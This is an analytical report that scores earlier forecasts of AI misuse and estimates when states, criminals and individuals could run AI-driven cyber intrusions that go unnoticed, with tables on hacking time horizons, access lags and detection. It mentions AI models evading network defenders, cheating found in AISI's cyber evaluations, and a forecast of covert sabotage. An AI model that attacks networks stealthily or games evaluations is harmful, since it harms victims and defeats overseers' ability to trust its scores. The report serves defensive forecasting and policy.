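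The first judgement in the table is hard to score because too many things besides AI affect incident counts, including which incidents victims report. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. Its annual count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the next year, then fell to 80. It would be absurd to conclude from these counts that attackers harnessed AI in 2025 and lost the ability in 2026.

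The NCSC correctly predicted which actors would make sophisticated use of AI, but it was wrong about what would enable them to do so. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 presumably had money and expertise, but it used an ordinary commercial model rather than one trained on its own collection of attack data. The NCSC had considered such data crucial. Within months of the end of the two-year forecast period, a lone activist was running a similar campaign with stolen access to the same company's models.

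By 2026 AI systems could also carry out a whole attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs. The NCSC had expected skilled people to stay involved until 2027. That half of its judgement is still unresolved, because no criminal or state is publicly known to have run an advanced attack without skilled people.

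A forecast's score can also change within weeks. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were finding far more flaws in their software but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are about different things and could both be true, but someone scoring a forecast would probably have reached a different conclusion from each.

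The newest assessment may already be going out of date. Less than a month after it took a cautious view of autonomous attacks, the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had also judged earlier in 2026 that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. That seems to have begun already, with the autumn's attacks.

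A warning can also prevent the event it describes. O'Sullivan reports that the government has given £60 million to a first phase of AI defences and £70 million to a centre to look for weaknesses in infrastructure. If no AI-powered ransomware attack happens by 2028, that could mean the forecast was wrong or that this spending prevented one. The NCSC partly dealt with this problem in 2025 by making one judgement conditional. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change.

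### The 2018 report on malicious use

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. They considered threats that were already possible or could plausibly become so within five years. They expected AI to make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute.

| Threat | By early 2023 | By December 2026 | Mark |
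|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, personalised phishing | Mostly demonstrations | In regular use | Too fast |
| Convincing fake audio and video | Used in fraud and war propaganda | Common | Borne out |
| AI that finds and exploits software flaws | Mostly research | Used in real attacks | Too fast |
| Terrorists using commercial drones or vehicles that steer themselves | Only remote-controlled drones documented | Only remote-controlled drones documented | Too fast |
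| Attacks that are harder to attribute | No clear trend | No clear trend | Open |

Fake audio was already in criminal use by 2019, when an insurer reported that fraudsters had imitated a chief executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and fooled few people.

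The forecast for AI-assisted phishing was late by less than a year. The NCSC was already reporting in January 2024 that criminals were using AI for phishing. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the forecast's purpose. It was early enough to help someone designing email security, but it would have misled someone betting on the date.

The marks are rough because Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities. They called these threats plausible, which could be true even if they never happened, so the report is a good list of threats to watch but a poor test of forecasting skill.

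### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), makes unusually precise predictions, which are easier to score because they include numbers and dates.

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2026 the leading American company's best model solves all 40 hacking problems in a test called Cybench | Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the problems it ran, given 30 attempts at each | Slightly too slow |
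| By December 2026 that model has a hacking horizon of five hours | Models complete simulated attacks that take professionals about 20 hours | About right, perhaps too slow |
| China stays about six months behind until early 2027 | The best Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking | Borne out so far |
| China starts merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai still release competing models | Too fast, on public evidence |
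| China steals the leading American model in early 2027 | None yet | Open |

Dean's hacking horizon is the time a top team of five would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts, which differs from METR's time horizon. A five-hour hacking horizon therefore means about 25 hours of skilled work. By summer 2026, the best American models completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range, in six or seven of ten attempts. That suggests the prediction came true several months early, although the evidence is a single range without defenders.

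This success is little evidence that the predictions for 2027 are right. Dean's horizon grows from 24 hours in April to 200,000 hours in December, doubling about every 19 days. If a five-hour horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months, as time horizons on METR's tasks have recently, it would reach about 50 hours by December 2027. The 200,000-hour figure depends on AI automating AI research, which the record so far doesn't test.

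At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 security professionals agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's leading model before 2030. Such a theft would be an example of concealed harm. In a later poll, ten participants estimated a 46.9% chance that, if one happened in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. Dean adjusted this figure upwards for the scenario. By the participants' estimate, a scorer who checked a month after a theft would be slightly more likely than not to mark a correct prediction as wrong.

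Dean also predicted that the leading American company would covertly sabotage its Chinese rival, slowing it by 2% in December 2026. Outsiders could not detect so small an effect, and the rival might not be able to either.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The clearest forecasting mistake about AI capability was in biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. The respondents estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

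| Group | Median yearly risk at the time | If AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.7% |

Most of the experts expected AI to match the team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than those experts expected.

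The 1.5% figure is not necessarily the experts' current estimate of the risk. When they answered, they may have imagined the world of the 2030s, with other technologies and perhaps better defences. Some might also have decided, after seeing a model pass so soon, that the test was easier or less relevant than they had thought. The institute also asked about safeguards, and the experts' median fell back to 0.4% with stricter controls on AI models and on suppliers of biological materials.

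Events will do little to show which risk estimate was right. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would only slightly favour the lower estimate.

Experiments can give better evidence of whether the test matters. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. That is a difference of about four people versus five, so the result could easily have gone the other way.

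The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped somewhat, but it did not enable novices to do the work, even though a model had by then matched specialists on a written test. Newer models may help more, and the trial did not test skilled users.

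### Possible, useful, observed

The laboratory trial and the virology test measure different things. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to keep such measurements separate by distinguishing between plausibility, performance and observed use.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can this AI system do the harmful thing at all? | Experts or other AI systems try to make it |
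| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other tools? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost estimates |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this in practice? | Companies' monitoring, journalism, incident databases |

One successful test is enough to show that a misuse is plausible, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because better instructions or extra tools might have drawn out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, which would count a misuse as plausible if the system could manage it with further improvement.

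Performance includes cost, reliability and ease of use. Goldstein and Sastry describe an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest dangerous pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention but did not test whether a search engine would have served the students as well. For the third stage, they recommend recording who uses the system, for what purposes and how often.

The framework can apply to espionage in which an intruder uses a private copy of an open-weight model and stays unnoticed in a company's network for 90 days.

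Such an operation is plausible. Kimi K3 completed a long simulated attack in one of ten attempts. In a different experiment, on a company network, Opus 4.6 took over machines without the defenders noticing in three of ten runs. Doing both would take a better open-weight model, and the safety margin allows for one.

There is much less evidence about performance. Those contests lasted hours, while human spies already stay hidden for months. A fair test would compare skilled intruders with and without the model over months, and count how many in each group the defenders found.

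No such case is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one operation has happened, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard of it by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the forecaster's estimate only from 50% to 47%. If the chance of the public hearing of it were 90% instead, the estimate should fall to 9%. Goldstein and Sastry warn that claims about covert activity are hard to disprove for this reason, and that undetected cases may differ from detected ones.

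### Where forecasters went wrong

Most of the recent errors about capability were underestimates. The NCSC underestimated what AI could do inside a network, and the biology experts expected it to take longer to pass their test than it did. Goldstein and Sastry cite a similar case in mathematics, where progress on a well-known benchmark was well ahead of experts' forecasts by 2023. Dean's forecast of capability was more accurate, perhaps because it assumed that rapid progress would continue.

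The NCSC forecast too slow a pace, which is notable because a security agency has good reason to exaggerate threats. Ministers would probably blame it more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm.

Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to adopt AI sooner than they did, while the NCSC later underestimated how quickly people with few resources would adopt it. One likely reason for the change is that using AI in 2018 required specialists and training data, whereas using a chatbot requires only an account. Criminals now get a new ability almost as soon as everyone else does. The three to seven months before open-weight models catch up are short compared with the five years that Brundage and colleagues considered.

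Forecasters can also be wrong about who will cause the harm. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American analysts worried that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

Forecasts of damage have the weakest record, mainly because few forecasters said how much damage they expected. The NCSC, for example, predicted a greater impact without giving a number. The effects researchers have measured have often been smaller than AI's abilities suggested, as in the laboratory trial and most exposed influence operations. But those measurements leave out harm that nobody noticed.

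Six well-known forecasts are too few to support a precise correction. Broader evidence isn't encouraging either. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term technology forecasts from 16 papers, and in most of those papers, fewer than half the forecasts succeeded.

### How to word a question that can be answered

The NCSC's prediction about ransomware is ambiguous enough that two forecasters could both say 85% and mean quite different things. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that an AI system wrote, or malware that queries a model while it runs. People might also disagree about whether a supermarket's refrigeration counts as critical infrastructure.

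A clearer version would be: "Will ransomware that consults an AI model while running disrupt a service in one of the British government's official critical sectors between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, according to a public statement made by the National Cyber Security Centre or the victim before 1 July 2029?" This version specifies the event, the period and whose statement would settle the answer. The deadline for that statement is six months after the period ends, to allow for an investigation.

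Ransomware attackers reveal the attack when they demand payment, so this is a fairly easy case. For espionage, the question has to be about discovery: "Before 1 January 2031, will the NCSC, CISA or Mandiant report an intrusion that began in 2027, went unnoticed for at least 90 days, and in which AI agents did most of the technical work?" "Most" would still need a definition, such as more than half of the commands that investigators recovered.

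Investigators may never find out whether the attacker used a private copy of a model, so requiring this for a "yes" would make "yes" less likely without making the harm any rarer. A separate question could cover the use of private copies.

The chance that a concealed harm is reported by a deadline is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that, if it does, someone reports it in time. If a forecaster thinks an intrusion has a 60% chance of happening and, if it does, a 20% chance of becoming public by the deadline, the forecast should be 12%. Forecasters should state both of the numbers they multiplied, because a reader who saw only the 12% might think the harm itself unlikely. If nobody reports a case by the deadline, the question resolves as "not reported", which is different from "did not happen". Asking the same question again in 2033 would show how much had been missed.

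Investigators could also search for hidden harm instead of waiting for it to surface, by choosing 300 organisations at random and examining their networks thoroughly. If they found no long AI-run intrusions, and their search would have caught any that existed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such organisations had one. If the search would have caught only half, the limit would be about 2%. To measure the share caught, someone else could plant harmless test intrusions without the investigators' knowledge. Forecasts of the audit's findings could be checked within weeks of its completion, even if no victim had noticed an intrusion.

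## When could non-frontier actors cause concealed harm?

Non-frontier actors can already cause some kinds of concealed harm. Fraudsters and covert propagandists have models good enough for their purposes, and better ones would help them only a little. An intrusion that an AI system runs from start to finish without the victim noticing will probably not be possible until about 2028, though the date could easily be a year earlier or later.

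### Adding up the date

When a harm depends on what a model can do, its date is the sum of four parts:

date = *F* + *S* + *L* + *P*

- *F* is the date on which a frontier model can first do the harmful task.
- *S* is the extra time until a frontier model can do it without anyone noticing.
- *L* is the access lag.
- *P* is the time an actor needs to put the model to use after getting it.

The sum assumes that each part starts when the previous one ends. An actor who practises with an older model while waiting for a better one can shorten *P*, so the estimated date may be too late. That date is when the harm becomes possible, and victims would learn of the harm later.

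### How long a hacking task can AI complete?

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. The Decoder reports that its study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. The best model in 2019 had a 50% time horizon of 30 seconds. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had reached about three hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months from 2024 onward.

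Those figures are for models limited to two million tokens per task. With ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, so an attacker with money can get some future capability early by buying more tokens.

A doubling time turns a task length into a date:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(length needed / length now)

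A 20-hour task is 6.5 times the current horizon of 3.1 hours, or 2.7 doublings away. Those doublings would take 15 months from February 2026, until May 2027. Starting instead from 10.5 hours, the horizon with the larger budget, gives July 2026. Leading models completed a simulated 20-hour attack in April 2026, so both dates were too late, though July 2026 was much closer.

Peters (2025) also measured the pace and found a doubling time of about five months across five sets of hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates, made three months apart, and compares them with METR's results for software engineering.

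| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, software engineering, from late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The studies agree much more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are. Peters put the best horizon at six minutes in mid-2025, and Lyptus Research put it at three hours about eight months later. None of the doubling times in the table is short enough to produce that much growth, so most of the difference must come from method. Peters gave each model a single attempt and has accepted that the estimates of how long people take could be a significant reason for the low horizons.

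AISI's own measure has nearly run out of difficult tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. AISI could not tell whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. According to its list of publications, AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be careful with the scores. For *F*, an attack that a model has completed is better evidence than an extrapolated horizon.

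### A simulated company network

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 20-hour attack. GPT-5.5 completed it later that month in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). *F* is therefore April 2026.

| Stage | Months added | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models complete the attack | | April 2026 |
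| Open-weight models catch up | 6 | October 2026 |
| An actor prepares to use one | 3 | January 2027 |
| The attack must also go unnoticed | 13 | February 2028 |

The 13 months come from assuming that staying hidden requires a horizon five times as long. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, which take about 13 months at 5.7 months per doubling.

Nobody has measured that factor of five. It is borrowed from ordinary tasks, where GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success was about five and a half times its horizon at 80%. Borrowing it is somewhat reasonable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives observers less to notice.

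But a model that reliably completes its attacks can still set off an alarm each time. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking but hardly better at evasion. If evasion doesn't improve along with other skills, longer horizons won't produce it, and *S* depends on when someone trains a model to evade detection.

The factor could also be too high. When Opus 4.6 imitated known hacking groups in an experiment, defenders never noticed three of its ten attacks on the company network. For victims like those, *S* is already zero. The February 2028 date is a compromise between victims whose defenses AI can already evade and those whose defenses it may not evade for years.

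The date is also for an easy target. The Last Ones is a small network with a deliberately planted attack route, and the attack lasts hours. The ability to break into a well-defended network, or to remain inside a network for several months, would come later.

### Which input matters most?

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Earlier case | Later case |
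|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model can do the task | April 2026 | February 2026: December 2027 | September 2026: July 2028 |
| Extra horizon needed for stealth | 5 times | None: January 2027 | 20 times: February 2029 |
| Doubling time | 5.7 months | 3.6 months: September 2027 | 9.8 months: December 2028 |
| Access lag | 6 months | 4 months: December 2027 | 12 months: August 2028 |
| Preparation | 3 months | 1 month: December 2027 | 12 months: November 2028 |

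February 2026 is the release date of Opus 4.6, which later broke into a different simulated company network in all ten runs. September 2026 is the date for a harder target. By then, AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra, which later solved Zero Energy.

The stealth factor moves the date by about two years, more than any other input, and has the least evidence behind it. On GPT-5's curve, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 92% success. Requiring 99% success would raise the factor to about 280, which gives a date of November 2030. Changing the access lag from four months to seven moves the date by only three months.

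The estimate is July 2026 if every input takes its earliest value and March 2032 if every input takes its latest. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so early 2027 to early 2029 is a more useful range.

Sudden jumps like Mythos Preview's also cause forecasting errors. Epoch AI found a smaller jump, of two or three months, for GPT-5.5. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. Because forecasters have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, the earlier half of the range deserves more weight.

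### What happened by July

A six-month lag implies that open-weight models should not have matched the April jump until October 2026. They had not matched it in July, when UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 and found that it got less far through The Last Ones, on average, than Mythos Preview had in April. By October, the best open-weight model was about level with the leading models of March or April on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, a lag of six to seven months. These results fit the assumed lag, but one test can't establish that it will hold for future models.

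K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights. A criminal who can choose among many badly defended networks may accept one success in ten. By that standard, the lag was only three months, and an attack without stealth became possible around October 2026.

The wave of AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September fits this earlier date, as does the noisiness of the tools. This is weak evidence, because investigators have not said which models most of the attackers used, and many of the attacks exploited old weaknesses that did not require great skill.

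Open-weight developers may also catch up at hacking without aiming to. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks in AISI's April test, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, improving a model's programming will tend to improve its hacking too, as Moonshot found.

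### How long does preparation take?

Three months is a guess for a competent group. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy say that preparing an operation against a well-defended target usually involves researching the target, building infrastructure and developing tailored tools. They say this now takes months, but that AI agents could shorten it.

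An actor with a weaker model may have to build software around it to compensate. In the experiments behind *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, weaker models found all nine software flaws with the supporting software the researchers built, and none without it. That software took experts months to design. The paper grants that the need for this work would stop a typical attacker, but argues that it would not stop states or organised criminals, and that such software becomes a commodity once someone publishes it. Artex, a free program of this kind, was released two months after the paper.

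Novices now need less preparation for offensive cyber tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that human participants in exercises found the harder challenges very difficult with the chatbots of 2025. Publicly available models have since put such challenges within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. These were practice challenges without defenders, and RAND notes that AI may be helping defenders too. Claude Code also runs on a hosted model, so its maker can monitor its use.

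Money matters more to anyone who wants a private copy. According to Zhang, an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, costs roughly $40,000. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running it would take 18 chips, which would cost about $720,000. A state or a successful criminal group can afford that. An individual would have to rent the chips or wait about a year for a smaller model with similar ability.

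Zhang also points out that an actor with no deadline can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. Whether a model succeeds on the first attempt therefore matters less to an intelligence service than to an amateur who will try only once.

The next table applies these differences to the simulated network. The preparation times are judgements.

| Actor | Access lag | Preparation | No extra horizon for stealth | 5 times | 20 times |
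|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | 6 months | 3 months | January 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| Criminal group | 6 months | 6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| Individual with one good computer | 12 months | 6 months | October 2027 | November 2028 | November 2029 |

A state could cause concealed harm earlier than forecast by stealing a model's weights, training an open-weight model to be stealthy, or having skilled staff handle the steps where the model would attract attention.

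### Which harms have to wait, and for what?

The ranges below are judgements, and each should have about a two-in-three chance of containing the true date. "Now" means the actor could do it in December 2026, whether or not anyone is known to have done so.

| Harm | State | Criminal or armed group | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick intrusion by an unidentified attacker | Now | Now | Now |
| AI-run intrusion that the victim doesn't notice | 2027 to early 2029 | 2027 to mid-2029 | Late 2027 to late 2029 |
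| Mass fraud | Now | Now | Now, on a smaller scale |
| Covert influence | Now | Now, by hiring a firm | Single fakes now |
| Drone strikes in which the weapon secretly chose the target | Now | 2027 to 2030 | Unlikely before 2030 |
| Biological harm that AI made possible | Possible without AI | 2028 or later | No date the evidence can support |

**Intrusion.** A quick break-in requires speed and an attacker whom nobody can identify, but not stealth. The activist who got into at least 14 organisations shows that an individual can do this with a hosted model. States have gone further. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine in 2025, which requested its commands from a language model while running.

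Human spies already stay hidden for months, so the forecast concerns how much of their work an AI system could take over. The main effect would be to increase the number of operations. A service that can staff ten long operations might run a hundred if agents did most of the technical work. A reasonable range for when a state could carry out an AI-run intrusion lasting 90 days or more is 2028 to 2030. This is later than the range for the simulated network because nobody has shown that an agent can stay hidden for even a week.

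The unreliability of AI models is a smaller obstacle to attackers than it was. The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 had to check everything because the model invented results. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this problem is fading fast, and cite the maintainers of the curl software. In 2025, reports of invented flaws flooded programs that pay people for finding real ones, but by April 2026 curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI.

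**Fraud.** The dating-app studio's personas only had to keep up a conversation, which small open-weight models can also do. A fraudster is limited by the need to find victims, collect their money and move it before a bank intervenes. An individual can write to thousands of people but will struggle to open enough accounts to receive their payments. A better model does little to help with these tasks, so its release date is a poor guide to the amount of fraud.

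**Influence.** States can already run concealed influence campaigns, as can clients rich enough to hire a firm, while individuals lack enough outlets and helpers. Better models are still needed for a swarm of personas that runs itself and wins acceptance in new communities over months. Long-running agents are improving fast enough to make this plausible between 2027 and 2029, but this is the least certain date here because nobody has published a test of whether such personas could keep a community's trust.

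**Autonomous weapons.** Some states have weapons that can choose their own targets, and outsiders have no dependable way to prove that a weapon did so. Armed groups have drones but little need for autonomy while their enemies lack good jammers. Cheap guidance kits could lead these groups to adopt autonomy within a few years, and the supply of kits depends more on factories and smuggling than on the newest AI model. To remain unidentified through a long campaign, an attacker would need an untraceable supply line, which AI does little to provide.

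**Biological harm.** The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for 14 years without AI, so a state doesn't need to wait for a model. Novices mostly lack practical skill, as the 153-person laboratory trial suggested. They would also have to obtain materials from suppliers who may check their customers, and running a private copy of a model doesn't hide an order from the supplier. A skilled group could gain more from AI than a novice, but no published experiment measures how much, so the estimate of "2028 or later" mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

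Safeguards on open-weight biological models may not last either. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, but that its effects would not necessarily survive further training.

### Signs that would change the forecast

AISI, or anyone with a similar range, could test a prediction from the worked case. If the stealth factor is five, then by about May 2027 a leading model should be able to carry out an attack like The Last Ones without being noticed. AISI is adding active defences to its tests. If a leading model passes such a test in early 2027, the February 2028 date is too late. If none has passed by the end of 2027, non-frontier actors probably won't have the ability before September 2028.

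Several other events would change a single input.

| Sign | What it would change | New date for the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy by January 2027 | Access lag falls to 4 months | December 2027 |
| A state steals a leading model's weights | Access lag falls to almost nothing, for that state | August 2027 |
| China stops its companies from publishing their best models' weights | Access lag rises, perhaps to 12 months | August 2028 |
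| Evasion scores stay flat through 2027 | Stealth factor rises, perhaps to 20 | February 2029 |

An open-weight model that met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity would be a more general warning. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a single high-level goal. Thesis9 reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, meet it. With a lag of six or seven months, an open-weight model would meet it in May or June 2027.

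Zero Energy is an imperfect yardstick. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists features that set it apart from most company networks, such as having no cloud services or real users. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Further falls in run time would be a bad sign in themselves, because an attack lasting nearly two days gives a human security team time to respond.

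A laboratory trial in which novices with AI clearly outperformed those without it would move the forecast dates for biological harm earlier. Finding targeting kits in drones recovered from an armed group would do the same for autonomous weapons.

Better detection could delay the intrusion dates more than anything else. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that even modest improvements would sharply reduce attackers' chances, and a simple calculation supports this. If an intruder has a 50% chance of completing 300 steps unnoticed, doubling the small chance of detection at each step lowers that to 25%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want AI companies to help defenders build tools that sort through security alerts.

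Defenders also benefit from the access lag, because a non-frontier actor attacks the defences of today with a model that matches the frontier of several months ago. Suppose defenders improve steadily, so that the horizon needed for stealth starts at five times in April 2026 and doubles every 12 months. The actor uses the model nine months after the frontier reached that level. If *t* is the number of months until a frontier model is good enough, then

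2^(*t*/5.7) = 5 × 2^((*t* + 9)/12)

and *t* is about 33. The date moves from February 2028 to October 2029. If defenders improved as fast as attackers, it would never arrive.

That result holds only for organisations that install the new tools and act on what they find. In the range experiments, several defenders noticed the attacker and lost anyway. The useful figures are therefore how soon victims remove an intruder and what share of victims find the intruder without being told. In Mandiant's cases for 2025, 52% of victims found the intruder without being told. A rise in that share among small organisations would be especially good news, since an attacker with a second-best model is most likely to choose them.
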